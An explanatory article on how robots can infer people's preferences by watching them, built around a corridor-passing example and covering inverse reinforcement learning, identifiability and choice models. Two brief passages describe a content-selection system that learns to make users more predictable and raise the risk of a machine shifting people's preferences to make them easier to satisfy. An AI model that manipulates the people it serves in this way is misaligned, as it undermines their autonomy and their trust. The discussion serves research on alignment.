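# How far robots can learn people's preferences by observing them in social settings

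## What a robot tries to learn when it watches people

Preference learning is the part of robotics and machine learning that tries to find out what people want so that a machine can act on it. The evidence may be answers to questions, ratings or spoken requests, or it may just be behaviour, such as which way people step, how long they wait and how much room they leave. Learning from behaviour appeals to designers because it requires no extra effort from anyone, but the same step to the left can have many different reasons. In a social setting, such as a corridor, a shop or a sidewalk, there are more possible reasons because each person is also reacting to everyone else.

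Robots are becoming more common in such places. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025 by the 238 suppliers in its sample. Nearly half of them move goods. Hospitality robots were the second-largest group, most of them mobile guides, information points and telepresence machines. Machines like these can get in the way of passers-by. At the end of August 2026, a woman out on a run filmed a cluster of delivery robots from the company Coco clogging a Chicago sidewalk, ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco said the error had made several robots reroute at once, apologised, and said it took "safe and considerate operation" seriously. Engineers can define safety with limits such as a minimum distance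 or a top speed, but what counts as considerate depends on the pedestrian.

### Why designers do not simply write the preferences down

Designers usually tell a robot what to aim for with a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation or action is. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly favours the middle lane, and tries not to change lanes too often. A reward function for driving has to specify exactly how these goals trade off against each other. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify those trade-offs with any confidence. They report that in practice engineers often adjust a reward function by hand until the robot behaves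 as they want.

A person's aim may be easy to put into English. Abbeel and Ng suggest in a footnote that a driver is perhaps really maximising "personal happiness". A robot can't use that description until someone expresses it in terms of lanes, speeds and distances.

Rewards are also hard to write by hand for robots that move through crowds. In *SPLC*, a paper on robots that cross groups of pedestrians, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how designers have approached the task. Early rewards credited the robot for arriving and penalised it for collisions and for getting uncomfortably close to people, but gave no other feedback, which made learning slow. Later versions rewarded every bit of progress toward the goal, but a robot that relies too heavily on progress can move in an unnatural or short-sighted way. Rewards tailored to one scenario work better but take a lot of work to design.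 They argue that a hand-written reward may guide a robot around one pedestrian but fail to account for the lanes that form as a crowd moves.

In one study, a robot learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of short stretches of robot motion, but a program makes those comparisons using rules the designers chose. A stretch without a collision beats a stretch with one. If the two are equal on collisions, the stretch with more progress wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Time spent too near a pedestrian shifts those figures by less than 0.1, which is never enough to reverse the result. The robot therefore learns its reward without any input from pedestrians on how to trade speed against space.

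Designers cannot easily leave the numbers to users either. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe a robot whose behaviour depends on numerical weights for things like efficiency, speed and closeness to people, and note that people find these weights hard to set or interpret. What a person wants also varies with the room, the lighting and who else is there. Their system therefore takes ordinary speech. In a supermarket, a request to keep clear makes the robot swing wider around people. The request determines the direction of the change, and a language model chooses its size. How much delay the speaker would accept for the extra room is still a guess. Watching what the speaker does when leaving more room takes longer is one way to improve that guess.

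### Ana in the corridor

Suppose Ana walks down the same office corridor every day. When someone comes the other way, she can pass them closely without delay or take a wide path that adds k seconds. Let c be the longest delay she would accept to avoid a close pass. She prefers the wide path when c is greater than k, and the close pass when c is less than k. The robot can use a clock to measure k, which depends on the corridor and the people in it, but no sensor can measure c, which depends on Ana.

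When a robot meets Ana in the corridor, it has to choose for her between passing closely at once and making her wait k seconds so that it can pass wide. The right choice depends on c, the longest delay in seconds that she would accept to avoid a close pass. The robot doesn't know c, so it watches what Ana does when she meets other people. If she takes a wide path that delays her by 4 seconds, and if she always does what she prefers, then c is more than 4. If on another day she declines a wide path that would delay her by 9 seconds, c is less than 9.

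Chen and colleagues' labelling rules treat every pedestrian as if c were zero, because under those rules any gain in progress outweighs any closeness short of a collision.

The set-up assumes that Ana minds a close pass by a robot exactly as much as a close pass by a person. A recording of Ana among people cannot confirm this.

### States, actions and rewards

Engineers use standard terms for problems like the robot's. A *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions and speeds of Ana and the robot. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as slowing down or turning. A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in every state, or how likely it is to do each thing. People have policies in this sense too, and Ana's includes her habit of stepping aside for some delays and not for others.

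A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation that a person may care about. Ana's problem has two features: the seconds she loses and whether a close pass occurs. *Weights* are the numbers that set how much each feature counts for her. The simplest kind of reward function, which Abbeel and Ng use, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Ana's subtracts one point for every second lost and c points for every close pass. A close pass then scores minus c and a wide one scores minus k, so the wide pass scores higher exactly when c exceeds k.

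A reward function describes what is good by one person's standards, whether or not those standards are admirable. In one test, Abbeel and Ng had a demonstrator try to hit as many cars as possible in a driving simulator. The reward function behind the policy they selected gave collisions a positive weight, 0.234. For a considerate driving style, the weight was negative, about −0.077.

These pieces fit together in a *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, list its five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present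 state and action, however the agent got there. The value V of a policy π is the total reward it can expect to collect:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s₁ and a₁ are those one step later, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Value includes later rewards, so stopping to let Ana through may be the best move even though it brings the robot no reward at that moment.

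Real robots cannot observe the full state. Chen and colleagues include a pedestrian's destination and preferred speed among the things hidden from a robot. When a robot sees Ana drift toward the left wall, she may be doing so because she dislikes close passes or because her office is on the left.

### Recovering the reward or acquiring the skill

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL, as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The robot has the states, the actions, the way the world responds, and demonstrations, which are recordings of what the person did. It looks for a reward function that the behaviour appears to serve.

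*Apprenticeship learning* aims to perform a task about as well as an expert whom the robot has watched, whereas IRL aims to identify correctly what the person was after. Abbeel and Ng compare apprenticeship learning to teaching a young adult to drive, which people do by demonstrating rather than by stating a reward function. The robot can copy the expert's actions directly, without a theory of why the expert took them, or it can use IRL to estimate a reward function and then work out a policy that serves it. Abbeel and Ng took the second approach, and their method can match the expert's performance even when its estimate of the reward function is wrong.

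Gammelli and colleagues explain why a robot might need to learn an expert's reward and not only the expert's actions. For example, a robot might have to cross a city quickly and have an expert's routes to learn from. If it only copies the turns, it won't know which way to turn at an intersection the expert never visited. But if it notices that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can choose sensibly on streets that aren't in the examples. They add that the expert's best policy may not suit a robot with a different body.

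For a robot among people, probably the most important reason to learn preferences rather than copy behavior is that the robot's task differs from that of the person it watches. A robot that copied Ana perfectly would walk down corridors as she does, but it has to decide how to pass her, and that depends on what she minds and how much.

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the 2000 paper on IRL, has turned this way of learning into a general proposal about how to build machines. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. This works in chess, but Russell argues that outside the laboratory people are very unlikely to specify an objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue a wrong one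 just as effectively. His example is software that selects social media content to maximize clicks, which can learn to make users more predictable in what they click on, even though nobody intended that.

Russell would replace the standard model with three principles, which he also sets out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*:

- The machine's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
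- At the outset the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

Most of the novelty is in the second principle. AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine cannot be sure of the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and Russell finds it puzzling that most of them went on treating the objective as certain. He grants that if nothing will ever reduce the uncertainty about the objective, the machine loses nothing by acting on the average of the possible objectives. Suppose the robot thinks c is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and passing wide would delay Ana by 5 seconds. The average is 6, so it should pass wide. But if the robot may see Ana choose for herself before it has to act, it should keep both possibilities open, so that it can pass her closely if c turns out to be 2 and widely if it turns out to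 be 10. If it has already replaced both possibilities with 6, it cannot use what it sees.

In the formal version of the proposal, called an assistance game, the person and the robot both pursue the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. Quanta Magazine (2020) described groups at Berkeley, Stanford and the University of Texas that were already teaching robots preferences that people had never put into words.

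Russell lists some of the questions the proposal leaves open: how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people, what it should do when preferences change, and how to keep it from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The third principle also depends on a link between what people do and what they want, but Ana may be distracted or misjudge the gap. Researchers therefore add an assumption about how people choose, often the Boltzmann choice rule, under which people are more likely to choose better options but never certain to. If that assumption is wrong, the robot can become more confident in the wrong conclusion as it watches more.

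### Three standards of exact knowledge

Whether a robot can learn someone's preferences exactly depends on whether "exactly" means knowing the person's full reward function, their correct ranking of all outcomes, or the best action for them in the situations that arise.

The most demanding standard is to learn the full reward function. The robot would need to know every feature Ana cares about and the weight of each, including in situations where it has never seen her. It cannot learn all this from her choices alone. Doubling her penalties, to two points for each second and 2c for each close pass, would not change her behaviour, so the robot cannot infer the scale of her reward function by watching her. The scale doesn't matter while the robot serves only Ana, but the robot needs a common scale to weigh her wish for space against the hurry of the man behind her. A large set of reward functions,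 differing in more than scale, also makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. The set always includes the function that gives every outcome zero, since it makes all behaviour equally good.

A correct ranking requires less, because the robot must know which of any two outcomes Ana prefers but not by how much. If delays in the corridor come only in whole seconds, the robot can ignore the difference between a c of 5.2 and a c of 5.8, since both produce the same ranking. To find where the ranking changes from wide to close, it has to see Ana choose at delays just below and just above c, and those delays may never occur in ordinary use of the corridor. Even a perfect ranking of definite delays is not enough for the robot to choose between options when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one way of passing wide takes exactly 5 seconds, and another takes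 either 0 or 10 with equal chance. Someone who loses one point per second is indifferent between them, while someone whose loss grows with the square of the delay prefers the certain 5, although both people rank every definite delay in the same order.

Knowing the best action is the easiest standard to meet, and often the one that matters in practice. The robot only has to know whether c is above or below the k it faces. The two earlier observations put c between 4 and 9 if Ana always does what she prefers. In a corridor where a wide pass takes 2 extra seconds, the robot should therefore always pass wide, and learning more about c would not change that. If a wide pass takes 6 extra seconds, though, the robot doesn't know enough about Ana to tell whether it should pass wide.

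## Matching a person's behaviour without recovering their preferences

Before a robot learns from Ana, its designers have to decide whether it needs her preferences or only needs to behave as well as she does. The robot that meets her in the corridor needs to know something about her preferences because it has to choose how to pass her. A telepresence robot that stands in for Ana while she works from home has an easier job. It travels the same corridor and meets the same people, so it does well enough if it copies her choices about when to take the wide path and when to pass closely.

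*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) draws the same distinction for IRL in general: wrongly inferred preferences can still be used to imitate a person, but not to find out what the person wants.

### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

The algorithm that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 suits jobs like the telepresence robot's. It works with *feature expectations*, the amount of each feature that a policy collects on average, with later amounts counting for less:

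μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π), the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

Suppose that the wide path adds 2 seconds in half of Ana's corridor meetings and 4 seconds in the other half. She takes it when it adds 2 seconds and passes closely when it adds 4. Without discounting, she averages 1 extra second and 0.5 close passes per meeting, so her feature expectations are (1, 0.5). The robot can estimate both numbers from recordings without inferring why she behaves this way.

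It then goes through these steps:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Guess the weights. Among all lists of weights whose length is at most 1, pick the one under which the person outscores even the best policy so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed weights.
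5. Work out the feature expectations of the new policy, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

In the corridor, the robot starts by always passing closely, which gives (0, 1). Ana loses more time and has fewer close passes, so the first guess at the weights rewards each lost second twice as much as it penalises each close pass. The best policy for those weights is to go wide every time, which gives (3, 0). Now the robot loses far more time than Ana does. The next guess penalises both features, with a close pass penalised three times as much as a lost second, so c is 3. The best policy for that guess is to go wide when doing so loses 2 seconds and pass closely when it would lose 4. Ana does the same, so t falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

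The last guess would have been 3 even if Ana's real limit were 2.1 or 3.9, because she would have behaved the same way.

### What the match guarantees

The robot ends up with a collection of policies. A designer can look through them and pick one, or the robot can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its feature expectations as close as possible to the person's. Call the result π̃, and write μ_E for the feature expectations of the person, whom Abbeel and Ng call the expert. Suppose the two lists of feature expectations are within ε of each other. Then, for any admissible weights w,

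|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the difference in value between the robot's policy and the person's. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Weights are admissible if their absolute values add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1. This condition only fixes the scale of the weights, which for Ana means dividing both of her penalties by 1 + c.

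This bound holds for every admissible list of weights at once, including the true one, so the robot doesn't have to find out which list is true. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

The guarantee concerns average scores, so a robot can meet it while behaving rather differently from the person. In the corridor example, t is about 0.16 after the second policy. With a tolerance of 0.2, the algorithm would stop there, having found one policy that always goes wide and one that never does. A robot that uses the first on 35% of its runs and the second on the rest averages 1.05 seconds and 0.65 close passes per meeting, which is close enough to Ana's averages to meet the guarantee. But the robot chooses whether to go wide without considering how long the detour is.

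Abbeel and Ng also show that, with k features and a chance δ of failure, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough. For two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%, this comes to about 7,000. This bound covers the worst case, and far fewer can be enough in practice. In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of which a few carried rewards, a handful of demonstrations brought the robot near the expert's performance. A simpler method, which copied the expert's action in familiar squares and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

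Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that the learned weights can match the demonstrator's preferences only loosely. For the considerate style, the demonstrator preferred the right lane to the middle lane and the middle lane to the left. After a two-minute demonstration, the learned policy spent about as much time in each lane as the demonstrator had. The learned weights were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left, so they barely reflect the preference for the middle lane over the left. Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although they find that the values generally make intuitive sense.

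All this assumes that the features cover everything the person cares about. If Ana also cares whether the other person is carrying hot coffee, and no feature records it, the robot may do worse than she does by an amount proportional to the largest reward the features miss.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Ana's behaviour would leave her preferences ambiguous even if she were perfectly rational. People are not, and their mistakes add further ambiguity. A reward function fits her policy if, in every state, the action she takes is worth at least as much as each alternative, counting later rewards. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the rewards, and Ng and Russell used these inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to describe the whole set of compatible reward functions. That set includes the all-zero reward, which is uninformative. Cao, Cohen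 and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another uninformative function, which rewards whatever the person did and gives nothing for anything else. It fits all of Ana's behaviour but would not help a robot in a corridor where nobody has watched her.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the all-zero reward but doesn't determine c. At a 2-second detour, going wide beats passing closely by c − 2 points, and at a 4-second detour, passing closely beats going wide by 4 − c. One version of the rule adds these margins, but the sum is 2 for every c between 2 and 4, so it doesn't favour any value in that range.

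*Partial identifiability* means that several reward functions fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes it by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the evidence unchanged. The simplest is scaling, such as doubling all of Ana's penalties.

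*Potential shaping* changes when rewards arrive. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the state where the step ends, minus the potential of the state where it begins:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose Ana's limit c is 3, and she takes the 2-second wide path by spending one second stepping into an alcove and one second walking on. We can set γ to 1 because the meeting soon ends. The alcove has a potential of −5, and every other state has a potential of 0.

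| Step | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Pass closely | −3 | −3 |
| Step into the alcove | −1 | −1 − 5 = −6 |
| Walk on from the alcove | −1 | −1 + 5 = +4 |
| Wide path in total | −2 | −2 |

After shaping, Ana appears to hate stepping into the alcove and to enjoy leaving it. These changes cancel out, because shaping removes on leaving a state whatever it added on entering. The wide path still totals −2 and the close pass −3, so she goes wide under both reward functions. No recording of her choices in this corridor can distinguish the two functions.

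*Redistribution across successor states* moves reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose Ana's limit is 2.5 seconds, and stepping aside leads to a 1-second wait half the time and a 3-second wait half the time. With one point lost per second, the average is −2, so she steps aside. A reward function that gives −52 for the short wait and +48 for the long one also averages −2, so it predicts the same behaviour, although it would be a bizarre description of anyone's preferences.

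Skalse and colleagues worked out which of these changes remain possible for several kinds of evidence, each in unlimited supply.

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best policies of a perfectly rational person | Every change that keeps the same actions best in each state, including scaling, shaping and redistribution |
| The policy of a person who errs at random in a known way | Shaping and redistribution |
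| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | Scaling, in some environments other changes that preserve the order of rewards, and the rewards for impossible steps |
| Comparisons with errors that become rarer as the gap in reward grows | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons in which a person sometimes errs reveal more about their preferences than error-free comparisons, which show only which option the person prefers. The frequency of the errors also shows how strongly they prefer it, though Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

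How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the robot will use what it learns. If it only needs a best policy for the environment where it watched the person, nearly all of these kinds of evidence are enough, because any reward function that fits the evidence leads to a policy that is also best under the person's true reward function. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they don't show how to weigh uncertain outcomes.

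### Ana at three seconds

Suppose the robot that has to pass Ana has watched her go wide when this delayed her by 2 seconds and pass closely when going wide would have delayed her by 4. If she is perfectly rational, c lies between 2 and 4, so estimates of 2.5 and 3.5 both fit everything the robot has seen. But when the robot meets Ana at a spot where passing wide would delay her by 3 seconds, it should pass closely if c is 2.5 and wide if c is 3.5. More recordings at 2 and 4 seconds would not show which estimate is right, because both predict the same behaviour at those delays.

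The example is also easier than real life. The designers assumed that Ana loses one point for every second and c points for every close pass, rather than inferring this from her behaviour. That assumption rules out shaping and redistribution and leaves c as the only unknown.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) points out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the set that fits the evidence and treat it as the true one. It proposes choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the set, and uses that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a given purpose. The same recordings can be enough for one decision but of little use for another. For passing Ana at a 2-second detour, the loss is zero. At 3 seconds, either choice could be up to a point worse for her than the other, and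 the best the robot can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to half a point.

### Watching people in varied surroundings

The robot could, however, learn more about c by watching Ana somewhere else. Seeing whether she takes a 3-second detour would halve the range of possible values for c. If the robot can keep arranging detours in the middle of the remaining range, and Ana is perfectly consistent, five choices narrow c to within a sixteenth of a second.

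Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible if it can set up any environment on a fixed set of states and actions. The number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically.

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough under a different assumption about the person. They assumed that the person chooses at random in a known way that favours better options, so the frequency of each action carries information. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. The probabilities of the three actions in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies 2 independent numbers per state, or 20 in all, and leaves 10 free. These correspond to the values of the 10 states, which behaviour in one environment does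 not reveal. Observing behaviour under the same preferences in a second environment gives 30 equations for 20 unknown state values, 10 for each environment. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant, which does not affect behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether they differ enough. In this example, the equations must pin down 19 of the 20 unknowns, since the constant can never be determined.

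These theorems assume that the robot knows the person's policy exactly. Cao and colleagues note that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policy can produce large errors in the reward. The robot must also know the person's discount factor, which describes how far ahead they look. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small test with demonstrations from two experts whose discount factors were unknown. Every combination of discount factors had its own reward function that reproduced the experts' behaviour, and about 40% of those reward functions generalised poorly to new tasks.

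The person's preferences must also stay the same from one environment to the next, but it is doubtful that they do. Sethuraman and colleagues had to let preferences vary with the room and the lighting. If Ana's limit is 3 seconds in a bright corridor and 6 in a dark stairwell, combining the two sets of recordings will give the wrong answer for both.

To reduce the amount of observation needed, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose, from a fixed collection of environments, where the expert should demonstrate next. The learner first cycles through the collection to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to provide the most new information. They proved that, after the opening phase, the worst-case loss across the collection shrinks roughly in inverse proportion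 to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. A further error can remain in an environment outside the collection, because some parts of the reward function may affect behaviour only there, and more demonstrations in the original environments cannot remove this error.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes are still informative, because an expert who wanders evenly shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

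Another of their experiments compared learned rewards with copied behaviour in new environments. They trained several methods on 100 demonstrations, drawn either from ten environments of mixed similarity or from only one of the ten, and tested them in 1,000 new ones. On their measure of worst-case loss, the version that chose its environments without an opening phase scored 12.6, and simply cycling through the environments scored 19.6. Learning a reward from a single environment scored 24.4, worse than the 20.0 for copying the expert's actions there. So a robot gains little by learning a reward function unless it has seen the person in a reasonable variety of places.

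The experts in these experiments were simulations that followed the assumed choice rule exactly, in worlds with at most 49 states. The method also suits laboratories and driving simulators, where rearranging the environment is easier than getting another demonstration. People are unlikely to rearrange an office corridor to learn what Ana thinks of a 3-second detour, so the robot mostly has to learn from the detours that come up.

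### When matching is enough

Matching a person's behaviour is enough when the robot does the same task as the person, in the same surroundings and with the same abilities. The telepresence robot meets these conditions as long as it moves like Ana and the corridor doesn't change. According to Lazzati and Metelli, reward learning has succeeded in practice mainly for imitation and for designing rewards for training.

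Route planning comes close to being a large-scale example of matching behaviour without recovering preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that Barnes and colleagues (2024) built from Google Maps data. It learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The system can recommend good routes on familiar kinds of roads even if those parameters are not anyone's true preferences.

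Economists need to estimate people's preferences when they predict the effects of a policy that has no precedent. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Past behaviour alone could not show what Danes would do under a much lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would behave under other tax rates.

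A robot may have to apply preferences it learned in one place to another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers on a closed test track but will drive on city streets. The car has to apply the drivers' reward function to the streets, and it can misestimate both that function and how the streets work.

The reward function from the alcove example fails in this way. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped version, which gives −6 for stepping aside. In a wider corridor, a single step aside takes Ana past the other person. She doesn't have to walk on from an alcove afterwards, so there is no +4 to offset the −6. The true reward for the step is −1, so she would much rather take it than accept a close pass at −3. But the robot compares −6 with −3 and concludes that she would prefer the close pass.

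Skalse and Abate proved that if the chances of what happens next change even slightly in a single state, some reward functions that fit the old evidence equally well will rank policies in the new environment as differently as their measure allows. Redistribution can cause this. If the chance of the short wait rises from 50% to 51%, stepping aside averages −1.98 under Ana's real preferences, still better than a close pass at −2.5. Under the reward function with −52 and +48, it averages −3, so a close pass looks better. Changing how much later rewards count can have a similar effect. If the second step counts half as much as the first, the wide path through the alcove totals −1.5 under the original rewards and −4 under the shaped ones. The close pass totals −3, so it is worse than the wide path under the original rewards but better under the shaped ones.

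These are worst cases, and few designers would accept a reward of +48 for a longer wait. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that if people's real preferences are probably simple and the robot favours simple reward functions, its estimate may be close to the truth. Assuming that Ana minds every second equally is one such simplification. It excludes the strange reward functions, but the gap between 2.5 and 3.5 remains.

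That gap appears even in the same corridor if the robot's body differs from Ana's. Suppose the telepresence robot turns slowly and needs an extra second for every wide pass, so its detours take 3 and 5 seconds instead of Ana's 2 and 4. It can no longer match her averages of 1 second and 0.5 close passes. It gets closest by taking the 3-second detour on 70% of its runs and never taking the 5-second one. The 70% depends on the units of measurement, not on what Ana wants. If the designers had measured delay in minutes, the robot would get closest by taking the 3-second detour almost every time. Under Ana's preferences, it should never take that detour if c is 2.5 and always take it if c is 3.5.

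## Choosing a model of how the person makes choices

In the last section, Ana always did what she preferred. A real person who faces the same 2-second detour every morning will take it on some days and pass closely on others, so the robot can't conclude that c is simply above or below 2. It needs a *choice model*, an assumed link between what a person wants and what they do. The recordings don't contain this link, so any conclusion about what a person wants depends partly on how the designers think people choose.

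### The Boltzmann choice rule

The usual choice model in IRL is the Boltzmann choice rule. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × reward), where the *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. For Ana, going wide has a reward of −k and a close pass has a reward of −c, so

P(wide) = exp(−βk) / (exp(−βk) + exp(−βc)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − k)))

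She chooses at random if β is zero and nearly always chooses the option she prefers if β is very large. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when the two options are almost equally good.

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule of this form in 1959. Economists later showed that people's choices follow it if they add a random disturbance, such as a passing mood or a misjudged distance, to the value of each option and take the option with the highest total. The disturbances have to follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought the rule into robot learning in 2008 with *maximum-entropy IRL*, which matches the same feature expectations as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Many patterns of behaviour share these averages, and Ziebart's method selects the most random one because any other would add regularities that the recordings don't support.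 If each action has only one possible outcome, this gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Suppose Ana goes wide in 80% of the meetings where doing so takes 2 extra seconds. The odds that she goes wide are then 4 to 1, so β(c − 2) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and c = 2 + 1.39/β. The estimate of c therefore depends on β, which reflects how reliable the designers think she is.

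| Assumed β | Estimate of c | Predicted share of wide passes at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 1 | 3.4 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 60% |

Observing more mornings at the same spot would only confirm the 80%. Observing a detour of a different length is enough to determine both β and c if β stays constant. If Ana goes wide in 35% of meetings where the detour takes 4 seconds, only a β of 1 and a c of 3.4 fit both percentages.

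But β may change with hurry or attention. Suppose the 2-second detour is outside Ana's office, where she pays attention and her β is 2, and the 4-second detour is by the stairs, where she is usually looking at her phone and her β is 0.5. If her limit c is really 2.7 seconds, she will go wide 80% of the time at the first spot and 34% at the second. A robot that assumes a constant β will again estimate that c is about 3.4 seconds. At a 3-second detour, it will make her wait for a wide pass when she would prefer a close one.

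When the delay k equals c, the rule predicts that Ana will go wide half the time, whatever β is. Designers who can watch her at many detour lengths can therefore estimate c by finding the delay at which she does so. This works only if her lapses are equally likely in both directions. If she passes closely without looking up in a fifth of her meetings, and follows the rule with a β of 1 in the rest, the delay at which she goes wide half the time will be half a second shorter than her real limit.

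### Why the robot can't learn the choice model from the same recordings

Designers can't avoid these assumptions by having the robot learn how Ana chooses along with what she wants, because observation alone can't separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair, a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), though they assume it knows that policy perfectly for every situation.

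Every reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that produces π. If Ana goes wide at 2 seconds and passes closely at 4, all of these accounts match her behaviour exactly:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner would produce this behaviour whatever she wanted.
- Ana wants to do precisely what she does. Only those actions earn her points, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
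- Ana hates everything she does. Each action she takes costs 1 point, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- Ana enjoys delays and close passes, and always picks the option she enjoys less.

Watching a perfectly rational person in varied surroundings reduces the ambiguity described in the last section, but it doesn't help here because each planner already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to put a lower bound on the robot's worst-case *regret*, which is how much worse its behaviour turns out for the person than the best available behaviour would have been. Whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

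When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for the behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few instructions are enough to build each of the first three accounts from the behaviour, so these accounts are among the simplest fitting pairs. The fourth account is the true pair with two minus signs added, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish Ana's wishes from their opposites. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change this. Nor does penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function, since each of the first three accounts has either a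 trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is to conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they can't formalise "sensible". The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character long.

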